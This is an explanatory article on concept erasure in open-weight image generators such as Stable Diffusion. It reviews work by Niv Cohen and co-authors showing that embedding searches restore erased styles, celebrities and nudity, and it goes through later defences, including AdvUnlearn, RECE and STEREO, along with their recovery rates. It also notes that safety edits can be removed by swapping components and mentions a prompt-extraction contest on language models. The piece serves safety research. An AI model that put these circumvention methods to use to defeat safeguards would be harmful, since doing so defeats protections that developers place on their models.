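# Niv Cohen on whether concept erasure makes open-weight image models safe

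## What did Niv Cohen and his co-authors say about concept erasure?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a class of object, a celebrity's face or nudity. Image generators learn from huge numbers of pictures taken from the web, and developers often discover what they would rather have left out only after paying for the training. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Minh Pham, Kelly Marshall, Niv Cohen, Govind Mittal and Chinmay Hegde tested seven ways of erasing a concept after training and concluded that none of them fully removed it.

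Cohen is a computer scientist who works mainly on anomaly detection and AI safety. He received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2024, according to the biography for his talk *Addressing the Unexpected* (2025). He worked with Hegde as a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, whose VIDA Center lists him as a former research scientist in its profile *Niv Cohen*. When he gave the talk again, Cohen (2026) named "the limits on erasing concepts from deep models" among his research questions.

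### How the safeguards moved into the weights

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion, the model used in all seven of the 2023 tests, has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words. A U-Net uses those embeddings to predict which part of the unfinished picture is noise. The program subtracts some of that noise and repeats the process. The noise removal works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size.

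At every step the U-Net makes its prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two is roughly the prompt's contribution, and the program exaggerates it:

ε̃ = ε(x,t) + α[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, t the step, c the prompt, ε the predicted noise and α a number greater than 1. A real prediction holds thousands of numbers, but this example uses just one. If the U-Net predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and α is 2, the program uses 0.2 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.8. This moves the picture further towards the prompt than the prompted prediction of 0.5 would.

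The makers of Stable Diffusion published its weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does, so anyone can download, run and change it. This makes safeguards hard to enforce. The first release came with a filter that checked finished pictures for explicit content, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the filter was a separate piece of public code and users could turn it off. Methods that steer the picture during generation have the same weakness, because the user controls the program that does the steering.

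For Stable Diffusion 2.0 the makers instead filtered the training pictures and trained again, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time and only partly helped. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from the first and 417 from the second. Some users also reported that the pictures had got worse. If filters can be removed and retraining takes this much computing, the obvious remaining place for a safeguard is inside the finished weights.

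### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures at all, only the name of the concept. It uses two copies of the U-Net. One copy, with weights θ*, stays frozen. Training changes the other copy, with weights θ, towards this target:

ε_θ(x,c,t) ← ε_θ*(x,t) − η[ε_θ*(x,c,t) − ε_θ*(x,t)]

Now c is the concept to erase, such as the words "Van Gogh", and η sets the strength of the erasure. The difference in brackets is the same as in ordinary generation, but here it is subtracted. With the earlier numbers, 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, and η set to 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Adding the name raised the prediction by 0.3 before training and lowers it by 0.3 afterward. A thousand small updates of this kind are enough to make a request for a Van Gogh produce a painting in another style.

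The target includes c, the concept's name, and specifies what the edited copy should predict when the input is that name. It has no term for any other input that might lead to the same picture. The edit also changes predictions for other inputs, since they pass through the same altered weights, but nothing in the target guarantees this.

Gandikota and colleagues knew that a concept can appear in an image without being named in the prompt, so they offered two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net, and suits removing a named artist's style while leaving similar styles unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits removing nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that don't mention it. However, both variants train towards the same target.

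In the first version of the paper, from March 2023, the method's designers wrote that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", because the method changes the weights themselves. In the introduction they wrote more mildly that it "cannot be easily circumvented", but they also called the edited weights safe to distribute, which is the claim that matters to anyone thinking of publishing a model.

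### "A false sense of security"

Pham and colleagues' main finding, which applied to ESD and other erasure methods, was that "post hoc concept erasure in generative models provides a false sense of security." Post hoc erasure is done after training, unlike filtering, which is applied to the training data beforehand.

They tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by 19 September 2023. Five of the seven, including ESD, change the model's weights. Unified Concept Editing rewrites the cross-attention layers by a direct calculation. Selective Amnesia and Ablating Concepts train the model to respond to the concept's name with something else, such as a clown or a middle-aged stranger in place of Brad Pitt. Forget-Me-Not weakens the connection between the name and the picture. The other two methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, leave the weights alone and steer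 the picture away from the concept as it forms.

These techniques differ, but Pham and colleagues suspected that all of them amount to "input filtering". If so, the erased model can still produce the concept, and the edit has only blocked the usual ways of prompting it. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) put the idea in terms of probability in the final conference text of *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. P(x|y) is the probability that the model produces picture x when it receives input y. They believe current erasures lower P(x|y) only for certain inputs y. Ideally, an erasure would lower P(x), the probability of the picture over all inputs together, but nobody can calculate that for a model of this kind.

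To test the hypothesis they searched for special inputs, and these brought erased concepts back from models whose weights they had not altered.

Pham and colleagues assume in this test that the attacker has the model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, and has some example pictures and a fair amount of computing power. They concede that this gives the attack "limited practicality", since someone who types words into a website has no such access. Someone who downloads the model does. Pham and colleagues also bar the attacker from changing the weights, because they consider retraining an erased model on pictures of the missing concept a "trivial" way to bring it back. That restriction is artificial for a downloadable model, so the erasure methods face a weaker attack in the test than real users of an open model could mount.

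Pham and colleagues tested erasure on ten kinds of object, two celebrities (Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie), a handful of artistic styles, and nudity. For the objects, they generated 500 pictures at a time and checked how often a standard image classifier's first guess was the erased object. For the celebrities, they used a face detector in the same way. The table gives the percentages they reported in October 2023. The unedited model scored 77.9% on objects and 90.9% on celebrities.

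| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, after search | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |
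| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |

Average object recognition across the seven methods rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. For celebrities, Pham and colleagues reported a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%. For style, they asked 50 people to compare pictures with real works by the artist and rate from one to five how confident they were that the style was the same. The average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

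The 67.13% figure for celebrities is slightly off, because the seven results after the search average 65.6%. 67.13% is the average for only ESD, Unified Concept Editing, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, the four methods that the final 2024 text concentrates on for reasons of space. With the search, the averages in that text rise from 13.68% to 68.8% for objects, from 12.52% to 67.13% for celebrities and from 1.31 to 3.85 for style. The text still describes them as averages "across all methods". The search recovered objects least well from the three methods that moved to the appendix, so the published averages make the attack look about eleven points stronger on objects than it does across all seven. A safeguard that lets through 58% has still failed, but 57.94% is the better figure to quote for objects because it covers every method.

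### Were all seven "fully circumvented"?

Pham and colleagues grant that all seven methods are effective when the prompt names the concept. That is generous to Negative Prompt, under which the detector still recognised the two celebrities in 44.7% of pictures and the classifier still found a French horn in 62.4%, using prompts that simply named them. It is mostly fair to the methods that change the weights, though Selective Amnesia still produced churches 56.2% of the time. This effectiveness has some value, because an ordinary user who asks for an erased thing by name will seldom get it.

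They then write that all seven "can be fully circumvented", and here their own results do not quite bear them out. Under Forget-Me-Not, three of the ten objects stayed gone. After the search the classifier recognised a church in 0.0% of pictures, an English springer spaniel in 0.0% and a chain saw in 0.2%. Selective Amnesia held nearly as well for the chain saw, at 2.0%, and the springer, at 8.2%. With nudity, where the team counted exposed body parts that a detector found, the search only raised Selective Amnesia's average count from 2.5 to 5, and the final text admits that the attack was "not effective" there. (Cassette players also stayed rare under every method, but this means little, because the classifier recognised only 6.4% of them in the unedited model's pictures.)

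Pham and colleagues attribute the search's failures to damage that erasure did to the model. In those cases, they observed that the erased model also did badly on unrelated prompts, sometimes producing pictures full of visual debris. Safe Latent Diffusion fits this explanation, since its strongest setting was the hardest to get around and can change the whole content of a picture. If a model resists the search because it can no longer draw much of anything, nobody will want to use it.

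That is plausible, but Forget-Me-Not's designers had published training scripts only for erasing people. Pham and colleagues had to choose the settings for objects themselves, and adjusted them until the erasure appeared to work. The three objects that were hard to recover may reflect a heavier edit than the designers would have made. They are therefore poor evidence that Forget-Me-Not is robust, or of how much damage a robust erasure must do. The accurate wording would have been "largely circumvented, with exceptions that also damaged the model".

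### Does the search recover a concept or insert one?

A sceptic can accept all the numbers and still reject the conclusion. Because the search uses example pictures, it may be adding Van Gogh's style to the model rather than finding remnants of it. If so, a model that had never encountered Van Gogh would fail the test just as badly, and the search's success is no evidence about what the erasure left behind.

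Some of the results even seem to support this. People rated the recovered paintings as closer to the artist's style than the paintings that unedited Stable Diffusion made from the artist's name. For nudity, the average count was 99.75 in the unedited model, 26.21 after erasure and 170.93 after the search. A concept that comes back stronger than it was before erasure may not be only a remnant. One innocent explanation is that an artist's name specifies a style only roughly, and a search with real paintings to match can be more precise.

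Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two controls. In the first, they trained two small image generators from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. The same kind of search was much worse at getting a zero from the generator trained without zeros. In the second, they searched for four film characters in ordinary Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, the public picture collection that the team searched as a guide to the training data. Gwen Stacy hardly appears in it, and Spider-Man 2099 doesn't appear at all because his film came out after the collection did. The search again did far worse with the characters that were rare or missing.

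Both controls point towards recovery, but neither is very strong evidence. Pham and colleagues present them as sample pictures without success rates, results on handwritten digits may not carry over to Stable Diffusion, and "worse" doesn't rule out some insertion. They also report that inputs found on an erased model produce the concept in the original model too. In October 2023 they read this as a sign that erasure had only moved the concept elsewhere among the embeddings, but in the final text they inferred only that "some degree of input filtering is occurring". The weaker reading seems right, because an erased model shares most of its weights with the original, so an input that inserted the concept could easily work on both.

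A later paper of Cohen's, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It found that the same kind of search revives concepts erased with ESD-x and Unified Concept Editing but largely fails against some other methods. A search that could insert any concept into any model would not be expected to fail that way. A more general form of the worry remains, though. *TINA+*, a paper of August 2026, argues that regenerating a concept does not by itself prove that the model kept knowledge of it, because a search may reach the picture by a route that ordinary generation would never take. The 2023 results therefore firmly establish that a determined user can get the erased content out of these models, and it is likely, though less certain, that the content was there all along.

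### What Cohen himself has said

The 2023 paper has five authors, with Pham listed first, so statements about it shouldn't all be attributed to Cohen. All the quotes in the press release from NYU Tandon, NYU's engineering school, are Hegde's, and they go further than the paper. Hegde calls it "virtually impossible to fully excise any one concept" from a model that has reliably learned it, and says safety requires changing the training itself. The paper says only that there "may be a fundamental brittleness" in post hoc methods.

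The authors' tone also varied with the occasion. On the project page for an earlier, five-method version of *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues asked whether current erasure really works. Their short answer was "sort of" and their long answer was "Not really". On the conference slides for the paper, they limited the claim to "current" methods for Stable Diffusion and wrote that these "can provide" a false sense of security. That claim is easier to defend than the sentence in the paper, which covers every post hoc method for every generative model on evidence from seven methods and one model family.

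Cohen's own wording is in the abstracts of two talks. In the abstract for *Discovering and Erasing Unsafe Concepts*, a talk at the Technion in July 2024, Cohen began with a contest about language models, "where even our top defense strategy was breached", and then promised to show "a similar vulnerability" in the best concept erasure methods. Cohen used almost the same words in the abstract for *Discovering and Erasing Undesired Concepts*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2025.

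*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes how teams in the contest hid a secret string in a language model's instructions, built defences to keep it from leaking, and then tried to extract one another's secrets. Cohen's team, Hestia, took first and second place in the defence track. Its two defences were broken three times in total, according to the organisers' announcement, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024). Every defence in the contest was broken at least once, and Hestia broke all of them except its own.

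In both the contest and concept erasure, the defender prepares for the inputs they think of, and the attacker can look for others. But everyone in the contest knew that the secret was in the model's instructions in plain text. It is disputed whether an erased model still contains the concept. The contest therefore shows the risk of testing a defence only against expected inputs, but not what remains in an erased model's weights.

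Cohen announces "practical methods" for preventing unwanted pictures and, after describing the failures, asks what erasure would have to do to work on any input. At the Technion, he promised to discuss both "the opportunities and limitations" of one candidate. He does not call erasure hopeless in either abstract, and his position is more hopeful than Hegde's.

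## How did the designers of erasure methods respond?

ESD trains against one input, the concept's name, and Pham and colleagues bypassed it by finding other inputs that still produced the concept. The obvious fix is to search for such inputs during training. A developer erases the concept, searches for an input that still produces it, erases that input too, and then searches again, because blocking one input may leave others working. Researchers had long used a similar method on image classifiers, called adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from pictures altered to fool it. Between November 2023 and August 2024, at least four groups applied the idea to concept erasure.

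*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves Stable Diffusion's own weights unchanged and adds a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The eraser has 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. Training alternates between fitting the eraser to ESD's target and searching for an embedding that brings the concept back. A further loss term confines the eraser's changes to the part of the picture where the concept would appear. On ten everyday classes such as cars and dogs, paraphrased prompts still produced the erased class in 17.6% of pictures, against 39.9% for ESD, and Receler also preserved the other classes better. It was less effective at erasing violence, and prompts designed to provoke it still succeeded 59.2% of the time. When the model's weights are open, anyone can also remove the eraser and recover the original model.

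### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built their method, AdvUnlearn, on top of ESD. It nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one looks for the worst input w, for which the edited model's prediction comes closest to what the original model predicted for the concept c:

w minimises ‖ε_θ(x,w,t) − ε_θ*(x,c,t)‖²

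In the earlier Van Gogh example, the original model predicted 0.5 for the name and ESD lowered that to −0.1. If the edited model again predicts about 0.5 for some other input w, the erasure fails for that input. The outer optimisation then changes the weights θ so that ESD's target applies to w. A different input may now be the worst one, so the inner search starts again. Zhang and colleagues used thirty search steps per update and a thousand updates, which takes about 22 hours on a single graphics processor at 78.57 seconds per update.

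They measured robustness by the recovery rate, the share of test prompts that produced the erased content after a search had added a few words to them. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with real photographs; lower is better. Unedited Stable Diffusion scored 16.70. With nudity as the target, simply combining ESD with adversarial training cut the recovery rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48, and ordinary pictures looked visibly worse.

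Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that ESD's target contains nothing about what the model should keep. They therefore added a term for prompts r that have nothing to do with the concept:

total error = ESD's error on w + γ‖ε_θ(x,r,t) − ε_θ*(x,r,t)‖²

The second part grows as the edited model's prediction for r moves away from the original model's, and γ sets how much weight this difference gets. The prompts are 243 plain requests for a photo of some object. A language model first removed any that came close to the erased concept. Without this step, the final method's recovery rate for nudity was 38.03% instead of 21.13%. The term improves quality but reduces robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.7, pictures matched their prompts better, but the recovery rate rose from 13.18% to 36.63%.

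The trade-off was poor on the U-Net, where FID fell back to 19.88 but the recovery rate rose to 64.79%, not far below plain ESD's. Training the text encoder instead worked much better, giving a recovery rate of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34. The extra term is needed there too, because plain ESD on the text encoder held recovery to 3.52% but raised FID to 59.10.

The table compares Zhang and colleagues' figures for AdvUnlearn with their figures for ESD. "Added words" is their usual test. "Embedding search" is Pham and colleagues' test, for which Zhang and colleagues gave no ESD figures.

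| Erased concept | ESD, added words (%) | AdvUnlearn, added words (%) | AdvUnlearn, embedding search (%) | ESD, FID | AdvUnlearn, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24 | 21.13 | 39.44 | 18.18 | 19.34 |
| Van Gogh | 36 | 2 | 28 | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Church | 60 | 6 | 36 | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 58 | 14 | 48 | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48 | 4 | 24 | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 26 | 8 | 44 | 24.81 | 17.92 |

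This method is a real improvement on ESD against added words, and it also produces better images, except when the erased concept is nudity. Between a quarter and a half of embedding searches still succeed against it. Zhang and colleagues were not surprised, because such a search can represent objects that were not in the model's training data. They were making the sceptic's insertion objection about a test on which their own method did badly.

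### An encoder that anyone can swap

Zhang and colleagues present the text encoder as a plug-in. They trained it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then put it into other models without further training. In version 1.5, the recovery rate for nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In two less similar models, it fell from 90.14% to 61.27% (DreamShaper) and from 83.10% to 42.96% (Protogen), and the FID of both worsened by about four points.

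A company that runs image models on its own servers could find this very useful, since one training run protects several models, though unevenly. But being able to swap encoders also makes the safeguard easy to remove from a published model. AdvUnlearn in this form leaves the U-Net untouched, and the original text encoder is public, so anyone who downloads the model can put that encoder back and restore the unedited generator. The edited encoder is more capable than the filter that came with the first release, but it is still a separate component.

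It also fits Pham and colleagues' description of "input filtering" almost literally, because the edit changes how words become embeddings, while the U-Net still turns the old embeddings into the old pictures.

### RECE

Removing one concept this way took twenty-two hours. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) cut the cycle to 3.4 seconds by replacing both the search and the training with direct calculation. They started from Unified Concept Editing, which changes the matrices W that the cross-attention layers multiply each embedding by, so that the embedding c of "nudity" has the effect an empty prompt used to have.

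RECE then derives the embedding c′ that would have the old effect in the edited model. It does so by minimising, over all the matrices together,

‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

In a simplified case without the λ term, where every quantity is a single number, a W_old of 2 and a c of 1 give an original output of 2. If the edit lowers W to 0.5, then c′ = 4 gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, which fully restores the concept. The expression has exactly one minimum, which a formula gives directly. The method then edits the matrices again so that c′ also behaves like an empty prompt, and repeats the cycle with a new c′. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for nudity, after which the derived embeddings no longer produced any and more rounds would only have damaged the model.

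The λ term is meant to protect other concepts by pulling c′ towards zero. Neutralising an all-zero embedding would change nothing in the model, and the closer c′ is to zero, the less the edit disturbs other concepts. In the example, with λ at 0.25, c′ is 2 instead of 4 and recovers half the old output. RECE therefore erases a weaker version of the leak than the worst one so that the edit disturbs other concepts less.

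On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues also used, Gong and colleagues counted 66 exposed body parts after RECE, 121 after ESD, 186 after Unified Concept Editing and 646 in the unedited model. They also tested ten kinds of object requested by name. The erased object appeared in an average of 0.3% of pictures after RECE and 12.6% after ESD, while the other objects were recognized 78.5% of the time after RECE and 63.2% after ESD. Unified Concept Editing had already reached zero for five of the ten erased objects, so RECE could not improve on those results. ESD took 62 minutes on the same hardware.

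RECE's robustness results are less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. Gong and colleagues used three tests and reported the best average recovery rate, 47.89%. Nearly all of RECE's advantage over ESD comes from Ring-A-Bell, which tests prompts made without access to the model. The recovery rate on that test was 13.38% for RECE and 69.72% for ESD. On the two tests that use the model's weights, the rates were 65.49% and 64.79% for RECE, and 66.20% and 63.38% for ESD. Those two tests are the relevant ones for an open-weight model, and on them RECE is no better than ESD, which came out a year earlier.

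Gong and colleagues also noticed that RECE removed female nudity more thoroughly than male. When they prompted the original model with only the word "nudity", its images showed 89 female body parts and one male. The derived embeddings start from that word and have the same bias, so repeating the cycle cannot remove the male nudity that the word doesn't cover.

### STEREO

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates the search from the final erasure. The first stage alternates erasing and searching, as the other methods do, which badly damages the model (FID rises from 14.13 to 50.32). STEREO then discards that model and keeps only the inputs the search found. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from all those inputs and towards "anchor" prompts that mention the concept in a setting, such as a parachute in the sky, so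 that the model can still draw the sky. After STEREO erased nudity, its FID was 15.70, and the embedding search of Pham and colleagues succeeded on 4.21% of prompts, compared with 46.31% for RECE, 66.31% for AdvUnlearn and 86.31% for ESD. Srivatsan and colleagues concede that STEREO is slow and may not cope with several concepts at once.

STEREO has some advantage in this test because its first stage uses the same kind of search, though with different example pictures. Even so, its resistance is further evidence that the search cannot insert just any concept into just any model.

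The comparison also casts doubt on robustness figures generally. Zhang and colleagues had reported that the embedding search got past AdvUnlearn 24% of the time for the tench and 28% for Van Gogh. Using the same kind of search, Srivatsan and colleagues reported 91% and 51.8%. The set-ups differ (one used fifty varied prompts for each object, the other 500 pictures from a single prompt), but the gaps are wide enough that a designer's own recovery rate is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

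### How much of this did the 2023 paper cause?

The texts don't support describing two of the four methods as replies to Pham and colleagues' paper. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues cite it. Both tested against Prompting4Debugging and Ring-A-Bell, which other groups had published in September and October 2023, and Gong and colleagues also used UnlearnDiffAtk, published that October. All three attacks look for text prompts, and a designer who had read only those papers would have had reason enough to build a more robust method.

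Zhang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as one of four that exposed the weakness, describe it under related work, and run its test. But their own earlier work prompted their method more directly. Yimeng Zhang and Sijia Liu, the first and last authors, were also first and last on the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, and the team uses that attack to illustrate the problem on the second page and to measure success throughout. Their list of erasure methods also includes *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), in which Pham, Marshall, Hegde and Cohen offered their own remedy.

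The influence is clearest in STEREO. Srivatsan and colleagues call the 2023 paper the most relevant of the earlier attacks, open with a figure of its test defeating three erasure methods, and use that test for every kind of concept. They observe that most robust methods had been tested only against searches over a few words, and that the 2023 paper's search over embeddings is harder to withstand because it isn't confined to real words. Their abstract also warns of "a false sense of security", but this is weaker evidence of influence than the choice of test, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used the phrase in the title of a well-known 2018 paper on defences for image classifiers.

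That test still appears in robustness comparisons from 2025 and 2026 under the abbreviation CCE, for "circumventing concept erasure", and papers as recent as *VisualErase* (2026) cite its source. The documents establish that Cohen and his co-authors set a harder test, though they did not start the work on robust erasure alone.

### Robust erasure in 2025 and 2026

Designers of newer methods now try to beat the methods of 2024. *SuMa* (2025) confirmed that AdvUnlearn still fails against the embedding search and that STEREO withstands it "at the cost of image quality". Later comparisons measured the damage to other concepts. In *ActErase* (2026), STEREO produced none of the four erased objects, but its success rate on the objects it should have kept was only 38.5% to 59.9%. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) likewise found that STEREO and DUO, another robust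 method, resist recovery best but significantly harm other concepts. STEREO's modest FID had not revealed this harm, probably because FID averages over all sorts of pictures and barely changes when a model loses a few concepts closely related to the erased one.

Robustness also varies with the concept and the test. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) found that concepts erased by STEREO can return under Ring-A-Bell even when they stay erased under the stronger searches. Erasure resisted added words best for nudity, less well for Van Gogh and worst for garbage trucks. Several methods that erased garbage trucks also left the model unable to draw a tow truck.

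Some newer designs try to avoid the trade-off altogether. *SuMa* maps the erased concept onto a close neighbour, so that a request for a garbage truck yields a semi-trailer. *BARRIER* (2026) uses no adversarial training and limits the embedding search to a 13.68% success rate for nudity, though added words still succeed 37.89% of the time. Its figures for AdvUnlearn and STEREO are identical to those reported in the STEREO paper, so they are not an independent check. Li et al. report better robustness in *AEGIS* without any retained prompts, and the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* was the most robust in every category of its own comparison. One of these methods may last, but AdvUnlearn also looked strong in its designers' tests, so it is prudent to wait for independent results.

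There is even less evidence about newer image generators. Receler, AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO were all developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and *BARRIER*'s comparison in May 2026 used it again. AdvUnlearn's encoder lost much of its effect when moved to DreamShaper. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two open-weight families from 2024, differ from version 1.4 far more than DreamShaper does, because they replace the U-Net with a transformer and use more than one text encoder. Neither a single swapped encoder nor RECE's edit to the U-Net can be applied to them unchanged, so a good score on version 1.4 is little reason to trust an erasure in the models people download now.

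## What does Cohen count as real erasure, and do newer methods achieve it?

Every recovery rate in these comparisons depends on which inputs the testers tried, and nobody can list all the inputs that attackers will think of later. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall, Hegde and Cohen, April 2024) therefore proposed a measure of safety and an editing method, neither of which needs a list of prompts. Cohen is the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior member of the team.

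### Three measures of safety

Marginal safety is the chance that the model produces an unsafe picture, averaged over the prompts people use. An unsafe picture is any picture the developer wants to prevent, including an imitation of Van Gogh. Nobody can calculate this chance in advance, because attackers can choose new prompts once they have seen the safeguard.

Conditional safety uses a known list of prompts, C, and takes the worst result on it:

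S = max P(G(p) ∈ U), where p ranges over the prompts in C

G(p) is the picture the model makes from prompt p, and U is the set of unsafe pictures. Suppose the list has three prompts, which produce a Van Gogh 0%, 1% and 2% of the time. The score is the highest of these, 2%, even if a prompt missing from the list produces one 90% of the time. According to the four researchers, most erasure methods optimise this measure. ESD is an extreme case, since its list contains only the concept's name.

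A search for embeddings at set distances from the embedding of "Van Gogh" tested how far ESD's protection reached. ESD suppressed the style for the name and its close neighbours, but embeddings further away still produced it. The "input filtering" therefore seems to cover only a small region around the name, though the evidence is sample pictures, which don't show exactly where that region ends.

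Unconditional safety replaces the list with a limit on how complex an input may be:

L* = the smallest L for which max P(G(p) ∈ U) > ε, where p ranges over all inputs of complexity L

Complexity can mean the length of a prompt or, for an embedding, how finely its numbers may vary. The threshold ε sets how often an input must work before it counts. If ε is 1%, no prompt of five words or fewer works more than 1% of the time, and some six-word prompt does, then L* is six. A higher L* is better. The researchers limited complexity because they suspect that, for some models, a long enough prompt will always succeed. If so, those models could not meet a standard that covered inputs of every length.

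### Subtracting a concept from the weights

The proposed editing method starts by making the model better at the unwanted concept. The team fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30 pictures of the concept, half of them generated and half from Google Images. The change in the weights is the task vector, τ, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

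θ_new = θ_pre − ατ

Here θ_pre are the weights before fine-tuning, θ_ft are the weights after it, and α is the strength of the edit. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 1.00 to 1.10, its entry in the task vector is 0.10. With α at 2, the edited weight is 1.00 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80.

This calculation doesn't use a prompt. Every training picture has an empty caption, so the weights change in response to the pictures alone, whereas ESD trains against the concept's name. The subtraction that follows is arithmetic and needs no prompt either.

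The researchers acknowledge that the direction of the edit is independent of prompts but its strength, α, is not. They searched the original model for 100 varied embeddings that all produced the concept, and used them to judge how strong the edit had to be and which layers it should change. With fewer than five embeddings, a weak edit looked sufficient even though a new search could still recover Van Gogh's style.

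### Trying every input

Measuring unconditional safety exactly requires trying every input up to the limit. The team did this with a small generator of handwritten digits whose whole "prompt" is eight numbers. They erased the zero either by fine-tuning the generator to draw other digits when given the usual input for zero, or by subtracting a task vector. Given that input, the fine-tuned generator drew a zero 1.4% of the time and the task-vector generator 0.4%, and both scored 97.3% on the other digits, so a conditional test would rate them almost equal.

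The team then tried every point on a grid with five evenly spaced values for each of the eight numbers, a total of 5⁸ = 390,625 inputs. Some inputs made the fine-tuned generator draw a zero with very high probability, while the task-vector generator was much less likely to draw one at every grid resolution tested. The team considered six values per number infeasible because that would have required 1,679,616 inputs.

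This is good evidence that an edit can protect against inputs its designers never considered, at least in a tiny model. Even there, a grid leaves out the inputs between its points. The calculation is infeasible for a real image generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a single word by 768 numbers, so with five values for each, the number of combinations would have 537 digits.

For Stable Diffusion, the team reused the embedding search from 2023. Across ten kinds of object, the search found the erased object in an average of 0.2% of pictures after the task-vector edit, against 60.1% after ESD. But when the prompt simply named the object, the task-vector model produced it 10.8% of the time, and 26.1% of the time for a French horn. The search did worse than the plain name on all ten objects, so the 0.2% reflects the search's weakness more than the edit's success. Unconditional safety depends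 on the worst input, which makes at least 10.8% the fairer figure, though that is still far better than ESD's result under the search.

Resisting the search takes a much larger α than suppressing the name, and a larger α damages unrelated pictures. Leaving some layers unedited reduces the damage, but the best layers to leave vary by concept. The researchers did not know how to erase many concepts without seriously harming the rest.

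They acknowledged that this falls far short of a guarantee, writing that "provably perfect erasure is beyond the scope of this paper." They said every erasure method has an inherent weakness, because nobody can test it in advance against attacks that haven't been invented yet. They also argued that "model innocence", meaning that a model behaves as if its training had contained nothing unsafe, is not a sufficient goal. A capable innocent model might learn what "safe for work" and "not" mean, and combine them. That complicates Hegde's comment to the press that safety requires changing the training itself, because even perfectly filtered training would only make a model innocent.

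### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues presented their study of what an edit does inside the model at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Cohen is again the last author, and the team includes Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, two of ESD's designers. The results are some of the clearest evidence against Gandikota and Bau's 2023 claim that nobody could circumvent ESD.

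The study starts from a weakness in the usual test, which is that a normal-looking substitute doesn't reveal whether the model can still draw what was erased. If a developer erases dogs, asks for a dog and gets a pleasant picture of something else, the erasure appears to have worked. But a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a string of random letters.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how a prompt steers the image, so the model draws something else but can still produce the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the likelihood that the model produces the concept at all. The prompt still steers towards the concept, but the model draws something similar instead. This is the 2023 distinction between lowering P(x|y) for certain inputs and lowering P(x) across all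 inputs together.

Nobody can calculate P(x), so the team looked for indirect signs of it. They tested whether they could bring the concept back by searching for inputs that produce it, giving the model part of a picture, adding noise, or using a classifier to steer the unfinished image. They also looked at what the model drew in place of the concept.

The table shows the percentage of the time that a classifier recognised the erased concept, both when the prompt named it and after an embedding search. It also shows the percentage for concepts that the edit should have left unchanged. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse so that the model gets worse at generating the concept.

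| Method | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, after search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
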